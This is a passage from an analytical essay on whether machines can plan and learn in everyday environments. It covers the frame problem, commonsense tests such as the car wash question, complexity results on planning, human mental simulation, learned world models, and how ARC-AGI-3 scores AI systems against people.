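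People have similar weaknesses. They are worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups they seldom meet, and Hasson and colleagues expect FaceNet to show the same effect if its training pictures leave out some ethnic groups. Chess960 reduces the advantage players get from memorised openings. False analogies with known games can mislead both people and machines in unfamiliar ones. Robots that do well in one home may fail in another.

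A neural network's errors on unfamiliar inputs can be cautious rather than wild. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to move towards one constant value, often close to the best guess someone could make without seeing the input. Such a guess may be harmless when classifying a photograph, but it does little to help a robot decide how to open an unfamiliar cupboard.

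Premise 3 is therefore plausible about people, though they also reason with rules, but wrong about machines, which can interpolate very well. The sceptic can still say that interpolation depends on dense experience, and that a machine without such experience has to solve new cases some other way. The machine must also detect when this is necessary. Soar registers an impasse whenever its rules don't settle what to do, but the chess network has no such signal and scores the moves on a board with 15 knights as it would in an ordinary game. Even a machine that detects an unfamiliar case can fall back on search only if it has the resources to model the situation.

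## The computational cost of modelling an everyday environment

According to premise 4, a machine without people's shortcuts must model its surroundings, which takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Arithmetic seems to support this. A room with 30 objects, each of which can be in any of 10 positions, has 10³⁰ possible states if objects can share a position. A computer that examined a billion states every second would need about 32 trillion years to examine them all, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. The number of plans is also enormous, as in the earlier coffee example. A robot that can move any one of the 30 objects to 9 new positions has 270 possible moves at each step, and about 2 × 10²⁴ plans of ten steps.

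A planner can ignore most of these. If making coffee involves only the kettle, a mug, the coffee jar and a spoon, those four objects have 10⁴ = 10,000 possible arrangements. A program that records which arrangements it has already examined can search them all in a fraction of a second. Leaving out the other 26 objects reduces the number of arrangements by a factor of 10²⁶, so the amount of computation depends mostly on whether the machine can identify in advance which objects matter.

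### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a narrow version of this difficulty in 1969, when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. A statement about an action covered only what the action changed. "If the robot moves the kettle to the sink, the kettle is at the sink" implies nothing about the mug. To prove that the mug is still on the shelf, the program needs a further statement, called a frame axiom:

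if the mug is on the shelf in situation *s*, it is on the shelf in the situation that results from moving the kettle to the sink in *s*

In a 1969 example, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had to state that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the telephone book. A statement that an action leaves a fact unchanged is called a frame axiom, and with *m* facts and *n* actions, a programmer might need *m* × *n* of them. In a room with 30 objects and 270 possible moves, each move leaves 29 objects where they were, which makes 7,830 frame axioms.

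Logicians have largely solved this version. In 1991 Raymond Reiter replaced the frame axioms with one rule for each fact:

a fact is true after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it was true before and the action does not make it false

The room now needs one rule for each object's position, or 30 in all. But the programmer still has to list the facts worth tracking and everything each action affects, including side effects. For example, if the robot moves a tray, the mugs on it move too.

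The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem in a 1984 story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, which the robot pulls out of the room. It knows the bomb is on the wagon but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. This robot has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is still deducing consequences, when its bomb explodes. The designers teach a third robot to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, ruling out thousands of irrelevant consequences, when its bomb explodes.

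Jerry Fodor added an example in 1987 to show that assuming most things stay the same is not enough. He called a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge was on, so switching on the fridge changed every particle in the universe. The assumption works only for someone who already knows which properties to track. Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, had argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that rules can't supply this knowledge, because a rule about what is relevant needs another rule about when to apply it. He thought people avoid this regress because they never start from a list of facts; a practised cook, for example, sees the kitchen in terms of what to do next.

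All three were thinking of programs that reason from explicit facts and rules. A language model has instead learned from text which considerations tend to come up together. It doesn't search a list of facts for the relevant ones, so it might handle relevance much as Dreyfus's cook does.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four said to walk, although he needed the car at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes the long online discussion that followed, in which people connected the mistake with the frame problem.

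In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model ten times whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Five models gave the correct answer, "drive", every time, and 33 never did. People chose to walk less often than the models, but 28.5 per cent of the 10,000 who answered still did. One model's first answer was "drive", on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the extra food would cause more pollution than the drive.

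As that case suggests, a model can say "drive" without having thought about where the car needs to be. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore tested models on pairs of questions. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is the right answer, and a model that understands the problem should change its advice. They wrote 100 pairs on many everyday subjects, with a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, that reversed the answer people preferred. Their score is

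selectivity = *p*(needed) − *p*(not needed)

where each *p* is how often the model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving. A model that always says "drive" scores zero.

| | Demanding option when needed | Demanding option when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
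| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The best model, in the version available in July 2026, did as well as people. The human score is slightly too high, because the same people's answers helped decide which questions to keep. Models did worst on questions where an object had to be at the destination. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, their answer was correct (drive) only 46 per cent of the time on average.

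Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven openly available models preferred walking. The preference weakened with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount instead of ruling out walking. The six models that got the original question wrong switched to "drive" at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. These models were adding up cues, much as other models do in arithmetic, so a short distance outweighed the absolute need for the car.

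Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that hid an impossible step, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car with petrol, among numbers and practical details. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, models that had failed could often supply it. Some noticed the problem but carried on. The researchers kept the requests that caused the most failures, so the figures don't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use. These failures are a new form of the wide frame problem, since the model has the relevant fact but doesn't use it when it matters.

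Instructions can help, but not reliably. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials when a short prompt made it reason in set stages. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt from a commercial product, it was right in 0 to 30 per cent of trials. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it more likely to insist on conditions that didn't apply.

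Newer models do better on written questions. SimpleBench contains more than 200 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions and questions about space, time and social situations. Nine people without specialist knowledge answered 25 questions each and averaged 83.7 per cent. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists September 2026 scores of 86.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The human average has a standard error of at least 2.5 points, so these models are roughly level with people.

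*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer elementary questions. The top five were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt. The same five averaged 85.8 per cent on a stricter score that required consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. Much of that drop comes from requiring several correct answers, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, gets four answers in a row right 89 per cent of the time. Questions about what was in a picture accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

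The gap between models and people remains large for pictures and video. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) describes a test of 522 scenes with questions that people answer at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or who in a room has unspoken authority. People scored 93.1 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 53.6 per cent and the median of 25 models 30.9 per cent. The testers attributed 94 per cent of the errors to missed visual cues and only 5 per cent to faulty reasoning, and giving models more time to reason didn't help. Noticing who everyone else is looking at depends partly on knowing what to look for, so some of those visual errors may be failures to judge what is relevant. Picking up such cues matters more for a household robot than answering written riddles.

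### What the complexity results prove

A machine that knows which facts matter may still need too long to reason about them. Computer scientists have proved several results of this kind, using these terms:

- **NP** is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP.
- **PSPACE** is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of them.
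- **Undecidable** problems have no program that gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

"Quick" and "moderate" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Most researchers believe no quick method can solve NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that classical planning is PSPACE-complete. A classical planning problem consists of a finite list of true-or-false facts, their starting values, a goal, and actions whose effects are certain. The task is to decide whether any sequence of actions, however long, reaches the goal. Allowing any length matters because some plans are enormous. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 30 discs from one of three pegs to another takes at least 2³⁰ − 1 steps, or more than a billion, whereas making coffee takes perhaps a dozen.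 If only plans of moderate length count, the problem is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard but a proposed plan is quick to check.

Bayesian inference, or working out how probable something is given the evidence, has similar limits. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of facts that influence one another with given probabilities. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. Always answering "50 per cent" guarantees an error of at most 50 percentage points, and guaranteeing any smaller fixed error is NP-hard. These proofs allow networks of any shape, and the second allows probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Exact inference is quick if no two facts are connected by more than one path. Dagum and Luby also showed in 1997 that random sampling quickly gives good approximations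 in networks without extreme probabilities.

The most severe result concerns an agent that can sense only part of its situation and whose actions have uncertain effects. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, with no limit on the number of steps, deciding whether any strategy succeeds with more than a given probability is undecidable. With a moderate limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A planner can also give less weight to later rewards. If rewards count for 5 per cent less at each step, those after step 200 make up less than 0.004 per cent of the greatest possible total, so the planner can ignore them and still come very close to the best strategy.

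### Why ordinary problems are easier

These worst-case theorems rule out a fast method that works on every problem of a given type, but a robot only has to handle the problems it meets. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues this against the view that complexity theory limits what AI can achieve. Its main example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The problem is NP-hard, yet programs have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible.

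Finding a good solution can be much easier than finding the best one. Suppose a robot has to rearrange several towers of blocks on a large table. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but the robot can put every misplaced block on the table and then build the new towers. Any plan has to move each misplaced block at least once, and this one moves each at most twice, so it is never more than twice as long as the shortest plan.

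General planning programs can produce their own heuristics. FF, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel described in 2001, estimates its distance from the goal by ignoring the harmful effects of actions, so that a kettle moved to the tap also remains where it was. A plan that works in this simplified world is quick to find, and FF uses its length to judge how promising a real move is. If the goal is coffee, the simplified plan includes filling the kettle and leaves out the tea towels. A planner with no experience of kitchens can therefore select the kettle, provided it has a description of what kettles, taps and switches do. This weakens premise 4 considerably. The remaining difficulty is obtaining the description of the kitchen.

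Branwen's essay adds that engineers can change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. Faster hardware helps less. If the time needed doubles with each extra yes-or-no fact, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more facts in the same time, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

The essay is also right that the limits apply to people. If the usual beliefs about computation are correct, a brain can't solve NP-hard problems quickly in general either. Since people can make coffee in strange kitchens, either those kitchens aren't the hard cases or people's imperfect answers are good enough. Either explanation could also apply to machines. The sceptic can reply that evolution gave people the right shortcuts for their environment, but this leaves open how anything could find such shortcuts.

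### Finding the right heuristics

Applying one of Gigerenzer's simple rules is quick, but Maria Otworowska and colleagues proved in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018) that choosing a whole toolbox of rules is computationally intractable. No quick process, whether evolution or learning, is guaranteed to produce a good toolbox for every possible environment.

The result is at least as much of a problem for the sceptic's argument as for machine learning. If people have good heuristics, evolution and learning found them with no guarantee of success. Perhaps real environments have structure that makes the search easier, or perhaps people's rules are only moderately good. A learning machine can use the same structure and be held to the same standard. Neither supporters of machine learning nor defenders of premise 2 can claim that evolution had unlimited computing power.

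Iris van Rooij and colleagues went further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), arguing that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people behave in them. She has to produce a program of limited size that does slightly better than chance at responding as a person might. They prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that no practical method can do this in general. If the theorem applied to the actual world, it would make premise 5 true.

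Michael Guerzhoy identified a gap in the proof the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. The proof depends on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviour are distributed. It covers distributions far stranger than anything people produce, whereas human behaviour is a single, highly regular distribution. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" exactly and accounting for the assumptions built into a given learning system. The no-free-lunch theorem has a similar weakness, because it gives worlds that don't exist the same weight as the real one.

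Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof but doesn't show that human-like learning is easy. However, language models do far better than chance on Li and colleagues' paired questions, so at least that small part of human behaviour isn't among the hard cases.

### How people model only part of a scene

People seem to run small, crude models of their surroundings. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that the mind contains an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in video games. In their account, the engine starts from an uncertain estimate of where things are and runs a few rough simulations, and people base their judgements on the results.

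In one experiment, people judged whether towers of ten blocks would fall, and a model made the same judgments by simulating each tower. The positions of the blocks varied slightly between simulations to represent the limits of eyesight. The model's average answers correlated with people's at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. It also made some of the same mistakes. A few stable towers were so delicately balanced that a small error in perceived position would make them seem unstable, and both people and the model predicted that they would fall. A handful of simulations per tower was enough to account for people's answers.

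Other experiments suggest that the simulation leaves a lot out. Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found in 2020 that people watching simple physical scenes sometimes rate two events happening together as more likely than one of them alone. A complete simulation couldn't produce that result, because every run that contains both events also contains each one. Ilona Bass and colleagues proposed in 2021 that it occurs because people mentally move only the objects that seem relevant to the question. Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman reported in 2025 that people can follow about one moving object at a time in their imagination. Some physical judgements may need no simulation at all. For example, people can tell that a sealed bottle won't leak during a car journey without imagining how the water will slosh.

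Leaving things out is sensible if thinking is costly. Mark Ho and colleagues made this precise in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022). They give each simplified model of a task the value

value of the model = value of the plan it leads to − number of objects in it × cost per object

Suppose a cup of coffee is worth 10 points and each object kept in mind subtracts 0.1. A model with only the four necessary objects is worth 10 − 0.4 = 9.6, while a model with all 30 objects is worth 7. A model with three of the necessary objects but no kettle is worth −0.3 because the plan fails. Ho and colleagues asked people to plan routes through mazes, then tested which obstacles they had noticed and remembered. People were more aware of the obstacles that were worth including according to the theory.

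A scene with 30 objects has 2³⁰ possible models, or about a billion, depending on which objects are included. Comparing them all would take far more effort than using the best one would save. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that avoids this comparison. It starts simulating with almost nothing in its model, looks at the part of the scene where the simulation is heading, and adds an object only if it might get in the way. Similarly, a guest imagining the walk to the kettle would notice a chair in the way but never consider a shelf off the path. The program made good predictions with only a small subset of the objects, and it matched people's behaviour better than the alternatives did, both in planning routes and in judging physical events.

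Visual search works for an object that is in view, but not for a fact that someone has to remember. Lionel Wong and colleagues (2025) addressed this by combining two kinds of system. A language model retrieves whatever seems relevant to a situation and writes a small program that represents it, and a separate method then calculates probabilities from the program. On questions about invented sports events, this combination matched people's judgements better than the language model did alone. The language model selects what is relevant, a task Fodor thought nobody could explain, and the program keeps the reasoning consistent. However, the program will leave out anything the language model fails to retrieve, as with the car at the car wash.

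Given these findings, premise 4 is still true of complete models, but it is doubtful as a claim about what a machine needs. People don't build complete models either, and programs can copy the methods people use instead.

### World models that machines learn

A machine can also learn a world model from recordings, without a programmer having to describe objects such as kettles and taps. Training takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over all the predictions the model later makes. Two 2025 systems show how much the computation needed for each decision can vary with what the model predicts.

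Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, and then on 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The model predicts a compressed description of what the camera will see next, leaving out detail that is hard to predict. To choose an action, the system predicts the results of many candidate actions and picks the one whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. This took 16 seconds per action. With Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates the future video itself, the same procedure took four minutes per action, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. The robot picked up a cup and put it somewhere else in 80 per cent of attempts with V-JEPA 2, and in none with Cosmos. Sixteen seconds per action is still very slow for an everyday task, and the robot was sensitive to the camera's position.

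Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, learned the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play. Its world model runs at 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, fast enough for a person to play inside it. The agent practised entirely inside this model. In the real game, it then found diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in 0.7 per cent of attempts. The world model's memory covered less than ten seconds, so it could forget what was behind the player.

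Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates scenes from a written description at 24 frames per second and lets a user move around in them. The scenes stay consistent for a few minutes, which is long enough to simulate making coffee but far too short to simulate running a shop.

Realistic pictures are a poor guide to such a model's accuracy. The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* describes a test in which generators have to continue about 400 scenes plausibly. A video may have perfect lighting but show an apple flying upwards or bursting like a balloon when it should drop from a branch. The commercial systems, including Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0, scored about twice as high as the openly available ones, but all of them had the most difficulty with logical reasoning. They also made mistakes with falling dominoes and a simple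 electrical circuit. A robot that planned with such a model could choose an action because the model predicted an event that would never happen.

A world model can be a short program and doesn't have to produce pictures. GPT-6 Astra writes programs like this for unfamiliar games, and they take almost no computation to run once they are correct. What a model predicts seems to affect the computational burden at least as much as hardware speed does.

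### Predicting the world in advance

In online debates about superhuman AI, some people apply premise 4 to much larger tasks than making coffee. They argue that even a superhuman machine couldn't plan everything by simulation and would also have to learn from experiments, because simulating the physical world accurately takes too much computation. Engineers simulate continuous processes in small time steps, and smaller steps make the results more accurate but the simulation slower. Some systems are also chaotic, meaning that tiny errors in the starting conditions grow until the prediction is useless. Learned approximations are faster but make mistakes. Nvidia, for example, reported that an AI tool had cut a chip-design calculation from three hours to three seconds with 94 per cent accuracy, but a manufacturer would still want to run the slow version before production.

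The argument succeeds against anyone who expects a machine to get everything right without trial and error. The best reply is that a machine can choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable parts of its environment, watch what happens, and correct small errors as it goes. People catch a ball this way, without predicting where it will land. John von Neumann reportedly planned to predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

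Backup plans also make rough predictions more useful. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 94 per cent of the time, the job succeeds only 54 per cent of the time. If every step has an independent, equally reliable backup, a step fails only when both attempts fail, or 0.36 per cent of the time (0.06²), and the job succeeds 96 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that the machine notices when a step has failed, and that the backup doesn't fail for the same reason. A robot that has overlooked an important object may well overlook it again in the backup.

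## Learning an unfamiliar task in few actions

According to premise 5, a general learner cannot acquire equivalents of people's shortcuts with an acceptable amount of resources. Researchers can test part of this by giving people and machines a task that is new to both and measuring how much experience each needs to learn it.

The AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this kind of comparison in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because engineers can reach almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He defined intelligence instead as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how efficiently a system gains skill at new tasks, given what it already knows and what it experiences. With some weights left out, his formula for one task is

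efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is its average over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution goes beyond what the system met in training. Chollet expresses all three quantities as amounts of information, relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

Suppose Anna and Ben reach the same standard at a new card game with a difficulty of 0.6. Anna has hardly ever played cards, so her priors are 0.1, and she needs 0.5 units of experience. Her efficiency is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. Ben knows a similar game, so his priors are 0.9 and he needs 0.3 units. He learns faster than Anna, but his efficiency is 0.5 because he already knew most of the game. A program with Anna's priors that needs 5.9 units of experience has an efficiency of 0.1.

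Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest solution in every case. The formula also leaves out computation. Chollet noted that a fuller measure could include it, along with time, energy and risk.

### Atari games as an early test

For years, researchers made such comparisons mostly with games for the Atari 2600 console. In 2015 DeepMind described DQN, a program that learned 49 of these games by trial and reward, using only the screen and the score. On 29 of them, its score was more than 75 per cent of a professional games tester's. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN had played each for the equivalent of 38 days, more than 450 times as long. Pedro Tsividis and colleagues reported in 2017 that people can learn to play Atari games well within minutes.

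EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues presented in 2021, closed much of this gap. It played each of 26 games for two hours, or 100,000 actions, and its median score was above the human tester's. EfficientZero learns a model of each game and uses it to search ahead for good moves. Rewards are rare in many games, so a program that learns only from them learns little from most of its moves. EfficientZero also predicts a compressed description of the next screen and corrects its model when the real screen differs, so it can learn from every move.

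In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues reached human level with the same two hours of play and no search, using a larger network that reused its stored experience heavily. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, extended the original method to simulated robots. All these programs start with no knowledge of any game, much like the blank learner described at the start. They learn from so little play by going over the same two hours many times, which takes extra computation. Two hours is still longer than people need to learn a simple game.

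In 2021 Tsividis and colleagues described EMPA, an agent that learns a game by working out its rules:

1. It guesses the rules in the form of a short program, which covers the kinds of object in the game, how each moves, what happens when two touch, and how to win.
2. It uses Bayesian inference to update the probability of each guess after every observation.
3. It explores by bringing objects into contact when it doesn't yet know what will happen.
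4. It simulates possible moves and follows a plan that should lead to a win.

EMPA learned 90 simple games about as efficiently as people did, while standard learning networks needed far more play. However, EMPA received a list of objects instead of a raw picture, and its hypotheses were encoded in much the same language that the researchers had used to write the games. In Chollet's formula, these count as large priors. EMPA is good evidence that a machine with the right concepts can learn quickly, but those concepts were built in.

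### Games without instructions

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests and contests based on his definition. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 new games that come with no instructions, so the player has to discover even the goal. The games require only core knowledge, such as the assumption that objects persist, and contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a square. Nothing happens on the screen until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

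ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* discusses a game called cd82, in which one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both these controls and the goal, which is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones and usually add more.

The designers tried to stop players from succeeding by luck or memory. A program making random moves had to fail every level after the first, even with a million attempts at a move. The designers judged two games to be probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. They also kept 110 of the 135 games private, and made these harder than the 25 public games and different from them.

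The designers tested each game on about ten members of the public in San Francisco who had never seen it. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. A typical successful attempt took eight minutes. The designers kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All 10 people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

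### How the score works

The score for each level compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number a person takes:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system scores (10/20)² = 25 per cent. If it needed 100, it would score 1 per cent. Because the ratio is squared, a system earns almost nothing by trying actions at random. ARC Prize also stops a model when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, at which point it could score no more than 4 per cent.

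The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that at launch in March 2026, the human baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100 per cent. By late April, ARC Prize had changed both rules. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest moves, so a very low baseline partly rewarded luck. The baseline is now the median among the people who completed the level, and a level can score up to 115 per cent, which lets a system make up for one poor level.

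Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose a system matches the human figure on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 25 per cent

The final score is the average over all games. ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason at any length between actions without losing points.

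### Results from March to December 2026

No leading model reached 1 per cent at launch. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and then Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level.

From September, the scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its notes or reasoning and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter uses the AI company's own system to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense it when it gets too long. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize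 2026*.

| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. Many other models still perform very poorly. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Meta's Muse Spark Open, from October, scores 89 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of static puzzles, but 0.42 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

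Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 private games used for such tests. A person paid $130 to attempt nine games cost about $14 a game, or $19 with the bonus for finishing. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6 per cent for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent for $26,098 at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost less because more reasoning about each move greatly reduced the number of moves. Prices for a given level of performance are falling quickly, so these figures will become outdated.

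ARC Prize also runs a contest in which systems must play hidden games offline. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the limits as one graphics processor and nine hours, or about ten minutes a game if a system plays 55 games one after another. The leading entry at the first milestone scored 1.21 per cent. Tufa Labs eventually won with 72.56 per cent. Second place was 1.40 points behind, according to the runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The teams built their systems for this contest, so the scores are weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's, but they suggest that playing the games well doesn't require a giant model.

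### From false theories to compact rules

In early runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of these runs and found three common errors, which help to explain what changed.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not its role in the game. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never inferred that it should turn the container and then dip it to copy the pattern.

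Models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 took a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. This is a failure of interpolation, since the two games were only superficially similar. People made a comparable mistake in Dubey and colleagues' game when they headed straight for the princess.

A model could also complete a level without understanding why. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

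Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others. ARC Prize describes both as failures of compression, meaning neither model reduced its observations to a short, correct set of rules.

GPT-6 Astra did so in many games. It wrote a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of the game and planning moves. Opus 5 had already begun to translate games into algebra and write equations for reflections. To see why this helps, imagine a game in which a second block always mirrors the first across column 32. A full record of the screen contains 4,096 colours. The rule

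*x*₂ = 64 − *x*₁

predicts the column of the second block from that of the first, wherever the first one moves. A player who knows it can plan several moves without pressing a key.

Such rules also make the explosion of possibilities behind premise 4 manageable in practice. A game that allows all the keys, the undo command and a click on any square offers 4,102 possible actions per turn, or about 10³⁶ sequences of ten turns. With a correct set of rules for the game, a model can rule out nearly all of them. Astra's designers, unlike EMPA's, didn't give it a special language for describing games.

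### How much of the score belongs to the harness

A sceptic can object that people solve the games unaided, while the best machine scores depend on extra software. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built such software, called a harness, after studying three of the public games. With the harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but on another game it scored 0 per cent with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that hand-made strategies don't carry over reliably to unfamiliar games.

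Later harnesses were more general. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use the program to plan. The harness raised the combined score of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on the public games to about 99 per cent. When Opus scored below 80 on a game, the researchers ran Fable 5 on it and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the score.

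Provider adapters don't contain game strategies. In July OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved between moves and older material summarised, and reported a score of 38.3 per cent, compared with the official 7.8 per cent. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as the company reports them and their cost. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between companies less even.

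Chollet's distinction is sensible. With the standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after each move except for what it wrote in its notes. A person who forgot nearly everything between key presses would also play badly. The adapter gives the model a working memory, which people already have, and contains no knowledge of the games. For premise 5, the adapter score is therefore the better measure of what the whole machine can learn. The standard score is still useful for comparing models, and the 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much its score depends on memory.

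### Practice on similar games

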